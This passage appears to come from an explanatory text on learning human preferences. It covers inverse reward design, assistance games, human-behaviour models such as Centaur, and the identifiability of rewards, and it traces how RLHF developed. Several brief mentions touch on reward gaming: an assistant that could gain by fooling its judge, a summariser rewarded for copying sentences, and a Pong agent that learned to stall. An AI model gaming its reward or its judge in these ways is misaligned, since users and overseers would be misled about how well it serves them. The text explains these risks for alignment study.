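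The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target while staying off the grass, and trained it on maps of dirt and grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that followed the written reward drove through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot inferred that the lava could be harmless or disastrous, planned for the worst plausible case, and went around it. The method also helped in a version of the boat-race problem, where two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting ones for lava.

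It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as one of the familiar terrains, since some lava then looked like the target. Planning for the worst case can also make a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. The experiments involved no human designers, and the model assumes that designers' mistakes are random, so a designer who makes the same mistake every time would mislead it.

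### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noticed that all these methods have the same structure. A person picks an option c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ converts each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but can't score a push or a sentence. The probability of the choice is then Luce's rule:

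P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over all c′ in C)

If an option could lead to several trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The table gives the two ingredients for seven kinds of signal.

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour each choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either trajectory | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | That trajectory |
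| Correction | Any push | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Instruction | Any instruction in the robot's repertoire | Any trajectory that obeys it, with equal probability |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did or what the person expected |
| Written reward | Any reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |

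When a person compares flights A and B, the options are the two flights, the grounding maps each flight to itself, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Corrections take more work to interpret. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee past a laptop, and its owner can leave the arm alone or push it 10 or 20 cm away from the laptop. Each push affects one moment of the movement, so the grounding maps it to a whole path that bends smoothly through the new point and keeps the same start and end. Let d be the size of the push in units of 10 cm. The reward of the resulting path is w × d − d², where w is how much the owner cares about the laptop and d² is the penalty for the detour. The robot considers w = 0, 2 and 4 equally likely, and β is 1.

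The owner pushes the arm 10 cm. The probability of that push is 0.27 if w = 0, 0.58 if w = 2 and 0.27 if w = 4, so the robot now gives w = 2 a probability of 52 percent and each of the others 24 percent. The push is evidence that the owner cares about the laptop, but stopping at 10 cm suggests that this concern is limited. The formula gives sensible answers only if the robot has the right set of options. If it ignored the 20 cm option and compared only the old path with the new one, it would give w = 4 the highest probability, 49 percent.

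When signals are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities, using a different β for each type. Jeon and colleagues add that the type of signal a person chooses is also informative. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm probably thinks stopping is better than anything a nudge would achieve.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

The same framework lets a system choose which kind of feedback to request. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations provided the most information at the start, and comparisons became more useful later. A single demonstration is evidence against many reward functions at once, because the person chose that behavior over all the alternatives. A comparison rules out less, but the system can pick the options to compare based on what it is still uncertain about.

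Roboticists had already chosen this order deliberately. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to form a rough prior over rewards and then ask for comparisons. In their numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than asking for comparisons alone. It also makes poor demonstrations less damaging, which matters because people often find robots hard to steer. Bıyık and colleagues extend the approach in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) with a rule for when to switch from demonstrations to comparisons and a method that favors questions people can answer easily.

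Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that the unifying formula is often impractical because, for a demonstration, its denominator is a sum over every possible trajectory. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, compares demonstrations only with trajectories already collected. It assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the agent has done so far and that a failed one is worse than all of it. It then fits one reward to both these rankings and the person's comparisons.

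With limited feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the usual approach of learning from demonstrations and then fine-tuning on comparisons. Mixing types of feedback often helped. However, the feedback was simulated, and the simulated judge chose between trajectories using the same logistic formula that the algorithm assumes. The results show that LEOPARD uses such data efficiently, but real people may not give feedback that fits the formula. The assumption about demonstrations can also fail once the agent becomes better than its teacher.

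### Assistance games

In all of these methods, a person provides evidence and a machine interprets it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, instead treat the two as players in one game, now usually called an assistance game. Both act in the same environment and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior over θ and sees what the person does. The best pair of policies maximises

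E[ sum over t of γᵗ R(sₜ, person's actionₜ, machine's actionₜ; θ) ]

This objective has no term for teaching or learning, but both can raise the reward. In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, and can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

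Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

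Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to act differently. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot using maximum entropy IRL learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

Asking and waiting can be optimal for the same reason. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues contrasted assistance with learning a reward in one stage and optimising it in the next. Once the machine can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ, which is why the flight assistant booked B when v could be anywhere from $20 to $100. But if the traveller can answer a message tomorrow, learning v first is worth $15.63, as calculated earlier. If the airline will hold both fares overnight for $5, the assistant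 should pay for the hold, ask and wait. While it waits, it can reserve any hotel room she would need with either flight. If the hold costs $20, it should book B now. A two-stage system stops learning before it acts, so it gains nothing by waiting or planning around a later answer.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The 11 by 10 by 10 grid allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

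The researchers first fixed a model of the person. Shah and colleagues had shown that this turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still failed. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best variant built only 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. One neural network, given the history so far, produces four outputs:

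- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action

A tree search then uses these predictions to test sequences of actions, and training moves the network's suggested actions closer to those the search selects. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

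The choice of model for the simulated person also mattered. Models that assumed near-optimal play finished about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. Models cloned from 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their errors compounded. The best model combined the two approaches, using a cloned policy to guide a search for high-reward actions, and finished 44 percent in five minutes.

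In the final study, people built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert, in random order. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

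Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not compare the two. They explain that RLHF usually asks people to compare single responses, and that nobody could say whether one step left is more helpful than one step up. The imitation model they did test learned from only about nine sessions with the expert, so it was a weak baseline. The task also suits assistance games, because the person has an exact plan and the program can count correct blocks during training.

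For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and nothing to gain from fooling the user, though it could still gain from fooling the judge.

### Computation and the cooperative person

An exact solution requires planning over every belief the machine might form about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes such planning as too slow to run during an interaction, and gives an exact shortcut only for problems where one step can resolve the machine's uncertainty.

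*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that repeat many times. Over T rounds, the total reward that the system and the person earn together falls short of about 63 percent of the best achievable by an amount that grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. However, this guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too.

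A harder objection is that the best pair of policies assumes the two players have agreed in advance how to interpret each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person. In the office-supplies example, a robot that assumes the person is teaching it will misread her if she just makes what she likes best. If θ is 0.46, she makes two staples, and the robot concludes that θ is below 0.45. Fixing a model of the person, as in Minecraft, avoids the need for an agreement, but the assistant then depends on that model being accurate. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) has the assistant infer the person's biases and reward together. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead has the assistant try to increase the person's influence over what happens, which helps only if the person needs more influence.

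The game also assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a traveller trying a night flight for the first time. In simulations, an assistant with an accurate model of how such people learn improved their results, but one that treated their experiments as slightly careless choices by someone with settled preferences could leave them worse off than no help would.

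## If a model predicts what people do, does it know what they want?

An assistant in an assistance game depends on its model of the person. One way to get such a model is to train a network on records of what people did to predict what they will do next. Networks now do this well, sometimes better than specialised theories of human choice. But an assistant that can predict the traveller's next booking may still be wrong about what she wants.

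### Chess players and cooks

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess model designed to play the move a person would play, whether or not it is the best move. Its developers can tune it to players of different strength, and it matches human moves much more often than earlier programs did. They also extended their methods to predict human mistakes.

In chess, we already know that the players want to win. If a model predicts that a beginner will leave her queen undefended, it has learned about her habits. A tutor could use that prediction to decide what to teach her next, but an assistant that treated her moves as evidence of what she wants would help her make the mistake.

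Predictions of this kind also help machines work with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) used a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but when paired with a model that mimicked human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The agents designed for the human model also did better with real people, though less strongly, and the gains came from adapting to how the person played. In a further test with a planning algorithm, knowing about humans helped only if the planner had the exact model of its partner.

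An agent can also learn to work with people without a model of human play. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent called CoMeDi learned to handle a range of playing conventions. In one kitchen, people scored higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25.

Agents like these may still fail if a person wants something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners added onions anyway, making worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had all pursued the score, though in different ways.

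### A model of 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict human behaviour much more generally in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the key presses, and called the result Centaur.

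They trained it on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments that differed from the training data. The table converts their scores into the geometric mean probability that each model gave to the choices people actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
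| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new field | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers could compare them. The typical gain in these experiments was seven percentage points, which left much of what people did unpredictable.

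### What the critics found

Predicting the next choice is easier than behaving like a person over a whole session. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. People usually notice after several rounds and switch. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will predict most of a person's choices correctly, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch.

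Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play this game by feeding each of its choices back to it. Centaur responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people on that task (54.1 against 52.8). Both findings can be true because players can earn similar totals by different methods.

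Other critics suspected that Centaur ignores the task and relies on patterns in the sequence of key presses. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur could outperform specialised models even without any description of the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks tested.

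That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices. Those choices plainly did not follow the order, so a good predictor should have disregarded the order too. A stronger test kept only the key presses, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader check on smaller models they had trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "some points" but kept the layout of the text. Across 27 experiments, the models' predictions fell below chance on average. When they removed only the instructions, the models lost about a sixth of what they had learned. These models, at least, use the content of most experiments.

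The gains from fine-tuning carry over less to new experiments. Oh and Gobet found that a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict new people's behaviour in familiar experiments as well as one with 70 billion. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, though, only three of their 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, however, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that Centaur itself predicted people better than its base model did on new tasks from a larger collection, Psych-201.

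*Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a different objection, that successful prediction does not explain how people think. Binz and Schulz (2026) partly answer it in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. Their model, CORE, combines a few established ideas from psychology, such as memories that fade and learning from prediction errors. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur had trained on an earlier, smaller collection of studies. A fairer comparison is with a standard neural network of matched size, which CORE beat in all 62.

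When Binz and Schulz ran CORE as a simulated participant, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. One effect it missed was shoppers' shift towards quality over price when they see an inferior third option. This is the same kind of context effect as in the example of London without the free coffee, and an assistant that infers utilities from choices needs to account for it.

### What predictive models are good for

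Some human choices are too erratic for any theory to predict. Psychologists can use a strong predictive model to estimate how much of human choice is predictable, then compare their theories with that estimate. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to study how people choose between two products with four expert ratings each. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple rule missed, then revised the rule until it fitted as well as Centaur did. People can understand the revised rule, which is a weighted average of two familiar shortcuts.

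Predictive models can also stand in for people while developers train an assistant, as in the Minecraft experiment, or help researchers try out a study before recruiting anyone. A chatbot is usually a poor choice for these purposes. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting human choices. The gap between the models before and after this training grew over four generations of Qwen models.

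An assistant for one traveller also has to predict her own choices. The same study gave language models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, and found that these hardly improved predictions of that person's choices. Past behaviour may be more useful. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict what someone will do in one task from what they did in another.

### The fare cap

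Suppose our traveller's employer won't pay more than $400 for a flight. She values an hour at $60, so she would rather take B, at $480, than A, at $300, but she can't book B for work. She makes ten work trips in a year and books A every time.

An assistant trained to predict her bookings would get all ten right. If it also tries to infer v without knowing about the cap, it will become confident in the wrong value. Suppose it starts by considering v = 30 and v = 60 equally likely and takes β to be 0.02. Each booking of A is then 3.3 times as probable if v is 30, so after ten of them the odds are about 160,000 to one in favour of 30, the wrong value. When she asks for a holiday flight that she is paying for herself, the assistant books A, which is $60 worse for her than B.

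More varied trips may not correct the mistake. Flight C, at $390 and 6 hours, is within the cap, and she takes it over A 86 percent of the time. Suppose the assistant now estimates β as well as v. With v = 33 and β = 0.2, the choice formula predicts that she takes A over B more than 99.9 percent of the time and C over A 86 percent of the time. These predictions match her choices almost perfectly, even though the estimated v is little more than half the true one. The error would show if she were offered a $390 flight that takes 7 hours, but she may never be. She would choose that flight over A 65 percent of the time, while the fitted model predicts 1 percent.

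The problem is familiar in transport research. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel choices, warns that a learned reward can reflect constraints and beliefs that the analyst left out of the model. Here the employer's rule appears in the learned reward as a low value on the traveller's time. A false belief would have the same effect. If she wrongly thought that B was always late, she would avoid it however much she valued her time.

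### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Some uncertainty remains even when the assistant knows every constraint and has exactly the right choice model. This is partial identifiability. We have already seen that adding a constant to every flight's utility changes nothing, and that rescaling the utilities changes nothing if β changes to match. When people make a series of decisions, there is another large family of invisible changes, known as potential shaping:

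R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. The new reward adds an amount when the person enters a state and subtracts it when she leaves. If Φ is zero wherever a trajectory ends, the total reward for every trajectory from the same starting point changes by the same amount, so her choices between those trajectories stay the same.

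Suppose the traveller often changes planes in Frankfurt, and that we can ignore discounting. She may not care about Frankfurt, or landing there may be worth $100 to her and leaving may cost her $100. The gain and loss cancel on every journey that passes through, so both hypotheses predict the same choices, and no number of completed trips can show which is right. But if a strike grounded all onward flights, an assistant that had settled on the second hypothesis would pay up to $100 to get her to Frankfurt, where she would be stranded.

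Reward is also ambiguous when it depends on how an action turns out. If a flight is late half the time, we can add $20 to a traveller's reward when it is on time and subtract $20 when it is late, without changing the flight's average value or her choices. But if the airline becomes more punctual, the flight's average value will be higher under the altered reward than under the original, so the two rewards can predict different choices.

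These ambiguities are harmless if the assistant only has to imitate her in familiar conditions, but they matter when conditions change. Observing her in several environments can narrow them down, and so can fixing part of the reward in advance, for instance by assuming that staying at home is always worth zero. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

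The same work also notes that some predictions about new conditions hold under every reward that fits the data. In the fare cap example, the assistant's forecast for the next work trip with A and B on offer is similarly safe because the cap will still apply, but its forecast for her holiday is not.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

IRL needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their behaviour. Every such model is somewhat wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out how far behaviour can depart from the usual models before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

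Some errors do little damage. If the traveller is more careful than the assistant assumes, her β is higher than the assumed value, so the assistant infers utilities that are too large by a constant factor. Villin and colleagues make the same point about experts in IRL. The ranking of the flights stays the same, but the size of the utilities matters if the assistant has to weigh them against something measured separately, such as the nuisance of being asked a question.

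The reward inferred with the standard noisy choice model will also lead to the right actions, whatever pattern a person's mistakes follow, if the action she takes most often in every situation is the best one for her and the reward function is flexible enough to fit all her choices. This holds only for the situations in the data. The traveller who clicked at random one time in ten favoured the better flight on both routes, yet the inferred v of $128 led to the wrong booking once C appeared. The fare cap breaks the first condition, because she books A most often, and A would not be the best choice for her if B were really available.

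A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose the assistant assumes γ = 0.9, but the traveller doesn't discount at all. Under the assistant's model, a gain of $90 on landing in Frankfurt and a loss of $100 on leaving, one step later, cancel, so it treats rewards with and without this pair as interchangeable. For the traveller, the pair is a net loss of $10. If both amounts were 100 times larger, they would still cancel for the assistant, but the traveller would lose $1,000. The amounts can be arbitrarily large, so the error in the inferred reward can be too.

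Small departures from the assumed model can therefore cause large errors, but they don't always. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, too could construct small biases in behaviour that made the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Roughly, the assumptions require that one reward clearly fits the data best, and that the fit gets steadily worse for rewards further from it.

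If their assumptions hold, better models of people lead to better inferences. Experiments that Skalse and Abate cite are consistent with this. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested IRL with a range of models from behavioural psychology and found that errors were large when the model was wrong and shrank as it became more accurate. The fare cap is a different case because the assistant is wrong about what she could choose from, rather than slightly wrong about how she chooses. Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that mistakes of this kind can be catastrophic.

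### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

One might hope to avoid assuming a behavioural model by learning it from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

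p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already has a complete description of π, as a perfect successor to Centaur would. Even so, every reward function R is compatible with π, because we can define a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The table applies this to the traveller's ten work trips.

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What she books |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap travel, since her time is worth little | Takes the best flight | A |
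| To save time, at $60 an hour | Takes the best flight under $400 | A |
| Nothing at all | Books A out of habit | A |
| To book A, for its own sake | Takes the best flight | A |
| To spend as much as possible | Takes the worst flight for her purpose | A |

In other branches of machine learning, a preference for simple explanations often settles such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

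1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The "habit" explanation is just the policy plus a reward of zero, which makes it almost as simple as any explanation can be. The same goes for wanting to do whatever one does.
3. A sensible explanation has to say more, because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say by how much, for whom, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
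4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

If any reward function is possible, then whatever policy a system follows, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Observing the person in more environments may not help, whereas a wide enough range of environments can largely remove the ambiguities of the previous sections if the person acts optimally.

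The first, second and fourth steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, such as the fact that people often disagree about what is rational. But the fourth step is enough to show that we can't infer what people want from simplicity alone, since an assistant that can't tell a goal from its opposite is useless.

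### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

The theorem shows that we can't infer preferences from behaviour without making assumptions about the person, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

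We can easily find assumptions that rule out the absurd explanations in the table. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the traveller is not trying to spend as much as possible. If she cares only about price and time, and about both at least a little, she is not indifferent to everything and has no special attachment to A. That leaves the first two rows, which are the ones a real assistant would confuse. Both describe a sensible person with a sensible goal, so we can't use a general assumption about human rationality to choose between them.

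A specific assumption helps more. Suppose the assistant allows a 10 percent chance that some rule confines her to A. Whether or not the rule exists, v is equally likely to be 30 or 60. With β at 0.02, a traveller with v = 30 and no such rule would book A ten times in a row only 7 percent of the time, while one bound by the rule would always do so. After the ten bookings, the probability of the rule is 76 percent, and the probability that v = 60 is 38 percent. Had the assistant not allowed for a rule, the probability that v = 60 would be almost zero. If she keeps booking A, the record becomes stronger evidence of the rule and weaker evidence about v.

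The assistant would still book A for her holiday, since her average v is now about $41, below the $45 at which B becomes better. But it has reason to ask her first, because learning her v is worth about $23 by the earlier calculation for the value of a question. The assistant that had never considered a cap would have calculated that asking was worth almost nothing.

This works only because somebody thought to include the cap. It also relies on knowing β, because a very careful traveller with a v of 30 would also book A every time. Each further possibility added, such as loyalty points or a fear of small aircraft, makes the same bookings less informative about v.

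### Learning people's biases from data

Researchers have tried to treat mental biases in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives extra weight to immediate rewards. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An observer who assumes that people make only random mistakes would have to treat repeated choices of the smaller sum as a sign of what the person really wants. If the model includes the bias, the observer can attribute those choices to the bias instead, but as with the fare cap, someone has to think of including it first.

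In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network, without listing biases in advance. They used two kinds of extra information to get round the impossibility result. In one version, the network first trains on people's behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known, and so learns how they pursue a goal. In the other, the network starts close to noisy rationality and adjusts to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the approach met significant practical difficulties.

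The first version would work for the flight assistant. Suppose the traveller sometimes books work trips for a colleague who has told the assistant that an hour is worth $60 to him. If she books A for him too, something other than the value of time must be keeping her from choosing B. This inference assumes that she books for him the way she books for herself, and that the colleague meant what he said.

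Asking her whether she could have booked B would be quicker. Her answer is also behaviour, and in principle it has as many explanations as her bookings do. To learn from it, the assistant has to assume that she understood the question and answered honestly, which is much safer than assuming she was free to take every flight on the screen.

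## How does RLHF train a language model on comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people, usually paid raters, to judge which of several results from the system in training is better. A developer who shows a rater two answers knows exactly what the rater could choose. This avoids one problem with learning from the traveller's bookings, where the assistant didn't know that her employer had ruled out flight B.

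### Robots and Atari games

The method grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from judgements about which behaviour is better. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes it as well suited to simulated robots with many joints and non-human bodies. Early systems were small. In some, people compared whole trajectories of machines with four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features.

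Christiano and colleagues replaced these features with neural networks in 2017. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picked pairs of short clips from this behaviour. A person marked one as better, marked them as equal or declined to compare them.
3. The system refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

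The reward model scored each step of a clip, and the researchers used the clip's total score in the Bradley–Terry formula. They also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. An analyst who had made the same allowance for the traveller's random clicks would not have estimated her v at $128.

To choose pairs of clips, the system trained three reward models on different samples of the data and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This was a rough substitute for calculating the value of each question, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

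With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. On Enduro, a racing game, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat one that a comparable algorithm had trained using the real score. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The backflip mentioned earlier took 900 comparisons. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves made the comparisons for the backflip and two of the eight robotics tasks.

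People took three to five seconds to make each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. But they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on almost endlessly.

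### The step to language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the researchers fitted the reward model to these choices with Luce's rule for menus. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach GPT-2 a more cheerful or more descriptive style. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time.

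Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters liked these summaries better than human-written ones, but no better than the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some raters took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked much more closely with their raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered the feedback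 models' scores by only about five points.

Two projects extended the method to general assistants in 2022. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The training used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, 33,000 with ranked answers and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

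That comparison mixes the effects of imitation and feedback. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time over a model that had only imitated the contractors' written answers, which is a better measure of what feedback adds. Raters who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as often as the contractors who had, so the model had not merely learned the habits of its 40 contractors.

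Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected another 44,000 comparisons in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though the researchers caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

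OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes the company's announcement that it had used InstructGPT's methods, with slight changes to how it collected data.

### The pipeline

InstructGPT's recipe became standard. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text from the internet. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, such a model might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning, the behavioural cloning described earlier, trains it to answer instead. The fine-tuned model is the reference model, π_ref.

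Developers then have the model write several answers to each prompt x, and raters compare them. In each pair, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the other.

To build the reward model, developers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). They train it to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from earlier.

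The last stage is reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state and the whole answer counts as one action, so there is no later reward to discount. The policy π starts as a copy of the reference model, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3λ.

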